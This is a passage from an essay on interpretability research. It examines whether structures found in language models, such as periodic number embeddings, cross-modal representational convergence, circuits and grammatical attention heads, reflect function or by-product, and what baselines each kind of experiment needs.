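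Their evidence about how the models make the connection is stronger. In a 12-layer transformer, they identified attention heads that carry information from the object in the note to the position just before the missing word. By the end of training there were about seven of these heads on average, mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off raised the surprisal of the correct word (−log P) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76. The heads transmit which object the current note mentions. A fixed vector for "book" cannot contain that information, because the vector is the same whether or not the scene contains a book.

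## If many networks develop the same structure, is it useful?

Structure that appears in many independently trained networks may be useful, but its recurrence doesn't prove that it is. An accident of one network's random starting weights is unlikely to recur in all the others, so something the networks have in common must be producing the structure. Biologists often infer usefulness from convergent evolution, the appearance of similar traits in unrelated organisms. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved eyes independently because eyes are useful to both.

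But networks usually have other things in common that could give them all the same structure as a by-product. They may share training text, a way of dividing text into tokens, an architecture or an optimiser. Shared features of genomes can also be by-products. Biased DNA repair explains the conserved TGA stop codons of mammals, and the GC-rich isochores that mammals and birds share, better than selection does.

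### Periodic number embeddings

The language model Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. To find out whether the embeddings of these tokens follow a regular pattern as one counts upwards, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n and there are N numbers, the strength at period T is the squared length of

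F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)

where the sum runs over all the numbers. For T = 2, the exponential is alternately 1 and −1, so F is the sum of the embeddings of the even numbers minus the sum for the odd numbers. A period at which the strength is much greater than at neighbouring ones is called a Fourier spike.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and the static word embeddings GloVe and fastText. Earlier researchers had found the spikes in transformers, and many took them as evidence that language models learn structured representations of numbers.

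Fu and colleagues then left out the model. They represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text, and the spikes were still there. This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 and 203, so the counts jump every ten numbers.

A spike at period 10 means that numbers ten apart have something in common, but can one read a number's last digit off its embedding? Fu and colleagues tested this with linear probes that predict the remainder after dividing a number by T. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

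κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

As a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. Several models of roughly 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 2, κ was 96 for a transformer and 95 for Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. At period 10, κ was 85 for the transformer, which means that the probe got the last digit right for 86.5% of numbers. It was 78 for Gated DeltaNet and 29 for Word2Vec. An LSTM and the raw counts both had clear spikes, but their probes were at chance at every period.

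### How a spike can exist without readable remainders

The LSTM's spike at period 10 was even stronger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen with a simple construction. Write each number as n = mT + r, where r is the remainder and m is the number of times T goes into n. Then let the embedding be a single number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

With T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers from 0 to 9, the table shows the embeddings for a small and a large value of B.

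| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 | 40 | 41 |

With one-dimensional embeddings and two classes, a linear probe can only choose a cut-off. When B is 0.1, a cut-off at 0.7 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. When B is 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no cut-off classifies more than six of the ten correctly. Yet the strength at period 2 is the same in both rows. It depends only on the difference between the even and odd totals, and in both rows each odd number's embedding is exactly 1 above that of the even number before it.

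With T classes, N numbers and a large B, accuracy is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. For T = 10 and N = 1,000, this is 10.9%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the remainders are easy to tell apart. It fails if the periodic differences lie along directions in which numbers with the same remainder also vary widely. Fu and colleagues found this in the LSTM, where the variation among numbers with the same remainder was 8,569 times as large in its strongest direction as in its weakest. When they added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer as in a transformer, the ratio fell to 1,048. The probes then reached 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10.

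The theorem also states that spikes are necessary, in that no linear probe can beat chance without any strength at period T or its harmonics. This is slightly too strong. The proof shows that the average embedding is then the same for every remainder, so a probe can't use differences between averages, but a lopsided distribution can still help it. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −2, 1 and 1, while 1, 3 and 5 all have 0. Both averages are 0 and there is no spike at period 2, but a cut-off at 0.5 correctly classifies five of the six numbers as even or odd.

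### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which of its features produce the spikes and which produce readable remainders. The spikes hardly changed in any version, but the probe results changed.

| Training condition | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
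| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The last condition is an especially good neutral baseline because it keeps the architecture, the optimiser and the frequency of every number, but removes any connection between a number and its context. The spikes still appear, so number frequencies are enough to explain them. Training probably transfers these frequencies to the embeddings by updating common and rare tokens differently.

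A randomised network would have been a misleading baseline here, as it would be for the shift that Adam produces in token embeddings. Random starting weights don't depend on how often people write 50, so the randomised network's number embeddings would have no spikes, and the trained network's spikes could be mistaken for knowledge of arithmetic.

The readable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers occur, so in that sense the model has learned them, whereas the spikes come from the number frequencies. But learned structure can still be a by-product. For example, numbers ending in 0 often appear in estimates, and a model that predicts such contexts may group these numbers together without using their last digits for anything. Karkada and colleagues' circle of months arises from word counts in much the same way. The transformer whose numbers could not interact still reached 45,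 so much of the structure can form even when a model cannot do arithmetic on two numbers.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. This is only weak evidence that readable remainders help with addition. The second model had seen billions of tokens of text in which the numbers were meaningless, so it presumably also lacked other useful knowledge, such as which numbers are larger.

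The largest models contain more than the decimal pattern. In GPT-2, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were at chance, but in DeepSeek-V3 they scored 99, 84 and 92. The spikes common to all the systems do not have these periods, so the frequency of round numbers probably doesn't explain the extra structure. Fu and colleagues did not test what produces it.

### When remainders are useful

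Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, which let them vary how useful remainders are. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 700,600, the model has to give 056 as the last token of the answer, which is the remainder when 456 + 600 is divided by 1,000. Apart from carrying, every token of the answer is a remainder of this kind. With both optimisers tested, the models developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes at those periods were nearly perfect.

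In the other task, no number or sum exceeded 999, so each was a single token and the model never had to calculate a remainder. The spikes now varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

The two tasks also differ in that the models could memorise the short sums, because there are only about 500,000 of them and the models saw each about 1,000 times. A better comparison used six-digit addition throughout and changed only the tokeniser. The model developed the structure when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. Even this control is imperfect, because a vocabulary with a token for each six-digit number gives the model far fewer examples of each token.

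The number base also mattered. Models trained on six-digit addition in base 10 had readable remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10, and models trained in base 15 had them at 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the base is a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. Both 10 and 15 are, which lets the model split the problem into simpler ones, but 16 is not.

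These experiments come much closer to showing that a structure exists because it is useful, since the structure changed when the researchers changed its usefulness. But this conclusion applies only to models trained on addition alone. A model trained on ordinary text can acquire the same structure from the contexts in which numbers appear, so finding it in both kinds of model would not show that it has the same origin in each.

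### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim about convergence. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world.

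In their best-known experiment, the researchers ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through a vision model and the images' captions through a language model. For each image, they found the 10 other images with the most similar activations, did the same for its caption, and counted how many of the 10 neighbours matched. The average share of matching neighbours was higher for more capable language models.

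Researchers also compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes account of the similarities between all pairs of items. Let X and Y contain the activations of the two models, with one row per item, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

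Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that such scores mean little without knowing what unrelated representations would score. They estimated this by shuffling. If one pairs each image with the caption of a randomly chosen image, any remaining similarity is due to chance. They repeated this hundreds of times, took the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold τ, and rescaled the real score s:

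calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

### Why larger networks score higher by chance

For neighbour overlap, the chance level is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n items and each has k neighbours in each model. After shuffling, an item's neighbours in the second model are a random selection of k from the other n − 1 items. Each of its neighbours in the first model therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, so the expected overlap is

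k / (n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or just under 1%. It does not depend on the size of either network.

The chance level of CKA depends heavily on width, the number of entries in each activation. Let both models have width d, and fill X and Y with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One can then estimate CKA from the averages of its parts:

1. XᵀY has d² entries. Each averages zero, but its square averages n − 1, because random products do not cancel exactly. The numerator is therefore about d²(n − 1).
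2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each about n, whose squares add up to roughly dn². It also has nearly d² other entries, whose squares average about n. The exact average of the total is d(n − 1)(n + d), and the same holds for YᵀY.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives CKA ≈ d/(n + d), which is the same as

(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

The derivation is approximate because it divides averages instead of averaging the ratio. It agrees with an exact result in Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that for any two fixed sets of activations, the average CKA after shuffling is

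√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ measure the effective number of dimensions in each set, taking into account how unequally the activations vary. For the random matrices above, P is about d(n − 1)/(n + d), and the formula again gives d/(n + d).

With 1,024 items, two unrelated random representations would have a CKA of about 0.11 at width 128, 0.50 at width 1,024, and 0.80 at width 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this chance level. If activations of width 4,096 varied equally in only 50 directions, the chance level would be about 0.05. We therefore can't tell from width alone how inflated a real score is.

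Depth causes a separate problem, because researchers often don't know which layers to compare. They compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 32 layers each give about 1,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 would be 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks still have more chances of a high score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from this kind of inflation that similarity of structure alone is too weak a criterion for saying what a network represents.

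Gröger and colleagues corrected for depth by shuffling the captions the same way for every layer, finding the highest score over all pairs of layers, and setting the threshold from the distribution of these maxima.

### Which evidence for convergence survived?

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original experiment's 1,024 images and captions. For each score, they calculated the correlation between the capability of the language model and its similarity to the vision model. (They tested Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one set of activations can be rotated onto the other, on a smaller group of models.)

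| Similarity score | Correlation, raw | Correlation, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The trend in neighbour overlap barely changed, while the trends in the global scores became much weaker. Gröger and colleagues say that global convergence "largely disappears", although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not negligible. All 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than expected by chance on both neighbour overlap and CKA, so the doubt is only about whether global similarity increases with capability.

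They also tested whether the models agree on how close neighbouring items are, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very short distances. After calibration, they found no agreement for most pairs. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. The loss of the CKA trend may matter less to the original case than it seems, because the link that Huh and colleagues found between performance and similarity was limited to neighbour overlap, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

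### Is the calibration fair?

Shi and colleagues argue that global convergence is still an open question, because calibrating the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend. The threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best.

An invented example shows the problem. In a small model, the best-matching layers have a CKA of 0.50, and the highest chance level among all pairs of layers is 0.30. In a larger model, these figures are 0.55 and 0.45. Calibrating against the highest chance level gives a score that falls from 0.29 to 0.18 as the model grows. But if the chance level for the best-matching layers is 0.10 in both models, calibrating against that level gives a score that rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

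Shi and colleagues measured the trend within four families of language models by correlating model size with similarity to vision models. Calibrating the maximum changed the CKA trend from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, but hardly changed it in Pythia (0.93 to 0.89). When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

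The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Shi and colleagues predicted that the trend would not reverse if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but in LLaMA-1 it reversed then too. The comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues also found that calibration barely changes the trend for debiased CKA, whereas Gröger and colleagues' small-sample correction left no trend after calibration. The results may disagree because one group measured trends within model families and the other across them.

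The surviving trend in neighbour overlap can depend on how the activations are processed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing networks. With this clipping, Shi and colleagues found a trend of 0.84 for the middle layers of BLOOMZ. When they instead scaled each activation vector to length one without clipping, the trend was −0.92. Clipping may matter so much because a few outlier activations can dominate the similarities between vectors.

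*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global score that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap generally grew with capability even after calibration, so the paper concludes that convergence is not only local.

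However, every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the score mostly measures the same thing as a local score. Nearly all pairs shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links increased with model size.

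### How detailed is the agreement?

A set of 1,024 images is so sparse that an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only a few pictures of cars, a vision model and a language model may pick the same ones as neighbours because there is nothing closer. In a larger set, the vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions that mention the same make.

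Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. With 10 neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Among a million items, stronger language models were also no longer more similar to vision models.

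When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items, both the overlap and the trend were stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues agree that the number of items determines how fine a comparison is, and attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. The low overlap in a large collection is therefore compatible with real agreement at a coarser level, but it counts against the claim that the models have converged on one representation.

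Shuffling the captions could not have shown this. With 10 neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap expected by chance is less than one in a million, so even an overlap of 0.008 is far above it. A permutation baseline tests whether two models are more similar than chance, which is the weakest of the four things that "the network has learned this" can mean.

Shuffling also doesn't test why the models are similar. It removes the correct pairing of images and captions, and so removes every cause of similarity that depends on the pairing, whether useful or not. Pictures of cars look alike and their captions tend to contain the same words, so some overlap would appear even if the language model did little more than register which words occur. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks converge, but points out that in Huh and colleagues' mathematical analysis the networks converge on a co-occurrence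 statistic of the data.

A better neutral baseline would replace the language model with static word embeddings, averaged over each caption, and measure their overlap with the vision model. If the overlap were nearly as high as for a large language model, shared vocabulary could explain most of the convergence. If it were much lower, something else in the language model would have to account for the difference, though that could still be a by-product of predicting text.

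## Do causal experiments remove the need for a baseline?

Shuffled captions and randomised networks help to interpret measurements of an unaltered network. Experiments that alter a network while it runs need their own baselines. If switching off one part makes a language model give wrong answers, the model was presumably using that part, regardless of what a random network would have done, but the wrong answers can also have other causes.

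### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation switches off a component of a network, often by setting its output to zero. Performance can then drop because later layers may never have received a zero there during training, rather than because the network has lost the component's function. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing the component's output with its output on a similar input.

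*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". A sensible completion is a number above 73. The researcher changes 1973 to 1901, runs the model and saves its activations, then runs it on the original sentence, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the model now completes the sentence with a year before 1973, that component probably carries information about when the war began.

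A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs one task. Shi and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward layers, so a circuit is a set of links leading from the input to the output. Patching every link outside the circuit shows whether the circuit can do the task alone, and patching the circuit itself shows whether the rest of the model can do the task without it. Even 100 links have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test, so researchers usually test components one at a time and keep those with large effects.

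### When several mechanisms can do the same job

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the total support for the right answer exceeds 1, and two attention heads each contribute 2. Switching off either head leaves a total of 2, which is still enough, so testing the heads one at a time would leave both out of the circuit. Someone looking for a sufficient circuit could report either one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several distinct mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It differs from underspecification, where many explanations fit the observations equally well and the data do not show which of them describes a real mechanism. The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and SAEs, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods. To reduce underspecification, it recommends restricting the explanations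 one will accept, for example by keeping a probe simple. For overdetermination, it recommends more targeted interventions, such as switching off both heads at once.

An intervention can also have an effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Critics of patching have argued that it can activate such pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders have replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Both can be right, in which case being able to control a model does not prove how it ordinarily works.

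Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in all.

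They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if copying their values from one input to another changed the network's output exactly as copying the intermediate step would change the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches for just two algorithms.

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Both numbers fell as the network had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. A language model must compute far more than XOR, so it may have fewer explanations for its size. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten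 zeros from ones.

These counts overstate the disagreement between explanations. In one example network, four formulas for XOR had perfect matches, but two of them used the same neurons and differed only in which state of a neuron counted as "true". Other differences were real, since either of two neurons in the same network could represent the step "at least one input is true".

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate. These explanations may still be right about how the networks use their neurons. Neurons that contribute to computing the gate have a function in Cummins's sense, even though training did not give them that function. A claim about the effects of training therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network, even if the causal experiment on the trained network is perfect.

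### Causal explanations of networks that cannot do the task

A more serious problem arises when the explanation attributes to a network something it cannot do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. An intermediate step of the algorithm rarely has a neuron to itself, so the method uses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert activations into new coordinates, with one block of them reserved for the step. The test then goes as follows:

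1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Replace the reserved block of the base with that of the source.
4. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network continue.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the network's answer after the exchange matches the algorithm's answer after the same exchange. Researchers fit φ by gradient descent to make this score high, keeping the network's weights fixed.

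In practice φ is usually linear, but the method's definition does not require it. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that some activation produces each possible answer. φ can then be a lookup table. The mixed coordinates in step 3 can identify the two inputs, and φ⁻¹ can turn them into an activation that leads to the desired answer, so the algorithm would be in φ rather than in the network.

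To see whether this happens in practice, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other one. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear φ, randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing, scored 100%.

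Linear maps separated trained from untrained models much better than non-linear maps did. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress and approached 100% only at the end of training. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task.

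The choice of map can also change conclusions about where in a network a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps recovered the algorithm's intermediate steps in the first two layers but much less clearly in the third. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained version of this network.

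Although the method is causal, the problem looks to me more like underspecification than overdetermination, because φ is so flexible that the data cannot determine it. New test cases help, as they do with probes. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on names absent from its training sentences, it scored low, so the perfect scores must have depended on the particular names. A high score for a trained model therefore means little until the same procedure has failed on a randomised network and succeeded on new test cases.

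### Are circuits better than random circuits?

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers built by hand, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. One continues repeated sequences, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" (induction), and another predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function (docstring). The remaining two handle the dates of wars (greater-than) and sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi (indirect object).

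They set three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is patched, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any link should matter more than removing a link from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
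|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit, because the test counts only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher. A circuit that was always slightly worse than the full model would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the links from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each imitated the model.

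The circuits did much better against random ones, so despite their faults they are not arbitrary pieces of the network. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by joining random paths through the model. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits reproduced the full model's behavior significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's links. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

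In all four cases, patching the circuit did more harm than patching random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, patching the entire model did less harm than patching the circuit alone. Patching everything amounts to running the model on the altered sentence, which it can process normally, whereas patching a part mixes activations from two sentences. This mixture may cause some of the damage. Setting activations to zero instead removed the anomaly.

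All these random circuits were parts of trained models. Outperforming them shows that a circuit is special within its model, but not that training made it special. Testing whether training did so would require repeating the whole search on randomised networks, or on networks in which only some layers are random.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Researchers can also intervene while a network is learning. Saphra remarked that an internal structure formed just before a model improved at grammar, but this left open whether the structure caused the improvement. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested this in BERT, which learns by predicting missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a fully trained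 model harmed it more than removing other heads did.

Saphra co-authored the study, and her essay about it, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, explains why the earlier evidence was not enough. If the heads were vestiges, other parts of the network might still have adapted to their output, so removing them would disrupt the network even though it no longer needed them for grammar. Conversely, a structure that a finished network can do without may have been essential earlier in training, just as webbing for gliding might have been essential to the evolution of wings.

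Comparing finished models gave no evidence that the heads are important. Across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar or at predicting words, though the models may have differed too little for an effect to show. Changes during training were more suggestive, because attention abruptly began to follow grammar around step 20,000 and scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards.

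Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention that follows grammar, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

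| Grammatical attention | Word-prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The structure seems to help grammatical ability, but the paper's conclusion that it is necessary is too strong. Models with the structure suppressed kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing.

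The penalty may also have removed more than the structure in question. Grammatically linked words such as "football" and "match" also predict each other for other reasons, and a model that cannot attend from one to the other loses that information too. A good baseline would be a model trained with an equally strong penalty on attention between words that are not grammatically linked but are just as close and appear together just as often.

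Rewarding the structure made it form earlier, and grammar also improved earlier, which supports a causal link. But the final grammar score was no higher, and word prediction was much worse. Brief suppression slightly improved word prediction, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted too long, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention never happened. So whether a network depends on a structure can vary with when in training someone intervenes.

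### When do features form?

Researchers can use saved checkpoints to see the order of events in training without changing the training itself. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. It used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes the activations of all the checkpoints with one shared list of latents. Each latent has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the latent is present there.

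As expected from the results on random transformers, some latents were present before training began. These respond to specific tokens. Most others started to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, by which time the models had largely learned how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur. Latents that respond to the preceding token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue repeated sequences mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 latents, a language model tended to rate those that peaked later as more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31.

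For these models, step 1,000 is therefore a sensible choice for the early checkpoint that Saphra recommends as a baseline. A latent that forms much later probably needs further explanation, though it could still be a by-product of more complicated statistics or slow optimiser effects.

Ge and colleagues used ablation to link some latents to behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and its verb. Removing a few dozen latents disrupted the choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. But they had selected these latents for their estimated effect on the task, so it would help to know how much removing equally active random latents harms performance.

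Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers too often describe what a finished model does without asking why training produced it. Their main example of success is the induction head, an attention head that helps to continue repeated sequences. These heads formed as models became better at learning from examples in their prompts. Later work complicated this connection by showing that models rely less on the heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights, so a structure can evidently remain after its use declines.

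They also report that the harmful single-class neurons in image classifiers were remnants of early training. Findings from one finished model may also not hold for others. The paper cites work on circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, which found that the general mechanism was consistent while the components involved kept changing. An explanation that names particular neurons may therefore describe an accident of one training run.

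### Removing a structure and removing its use

Saphra's essay takes its title from the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European naturalists assumed that the markings were camouflage. A rival explanation was that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that the cuckoo finch lays in its nest. Some of the best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from birds that spread to islands without such parasites. Over generations, their eggs lose their intricate markings.

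Saphra presents the BERT experiment as the counterpart of this evidence, but the two support different conclusions. On the islands, the markings faded after they lost their use, which suggests that the markings persist because they are useful. In the BERT experiment, the researchers removed the attention pattern and grammatical ability declined. This suggests that the ability partly depends on the pattern, which could be true even if the pattern first arose as a by-product.

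A closer counterpart to the islands would be to train BERT on text where the same words still occur near each other but grammar no longer helps predict missing words. If the specialised heads still formed, their usefulness for grammar would not explain them. Such text would be hard to make, because grammar affects which words occur together. The experiments on addition came closer to this design, because changing the tokeniser changed whether remainders were useful.

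The experiments therefore support different claims, and each needs its own comparison:

| Experiment | Claim it can support | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation or patching of a finished network | The network uses the structure | Equally large interventions on other parts of the network |
| Matching a network to an algorithm | The network uses the algorithm's intermediate steps | The same fitting procedure on randomised networks, and new test cases |
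| Following checkpoints | Training produced the structure, at a certain stage | The starting weights and early checkpoints |
| Suppressing a structure during training | The network uses the structure, or needs it in order to learn | An equally strong penalty on something else |
| Removing a structure's use during training | The structure is there because the network uses it | An equally large change to training that leaves the structure useful |

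## Should the neutral account be presumed until it is refuted?

Researchers have rarely tested whether a structure still forms when it has no use during training. Most claims about function rest on weaker evidence, so researchers need a default view until such tests are done. Many biologists would presume that a pattern is not an adaptation until the evidence rules out neutral explanations, but others think this presumption has misled their field.

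### The case for the presumption

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the opposite habit in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, told a story about what each was good for, and accepted the story if it sounded plausible. Such stories confuse a trait's present use with its origin. Male tyrannosaurs may have used their tiny front legs to titillate females, but that would not explain why the legs became tiny. Spandrels are the roughly triangular gaps that neighbouring arches leave between them. Those in the basilica of San Marco in Venice are a by-product of the arches, though they hold such elaborate pictures that one might think the builders made the spaces for them.

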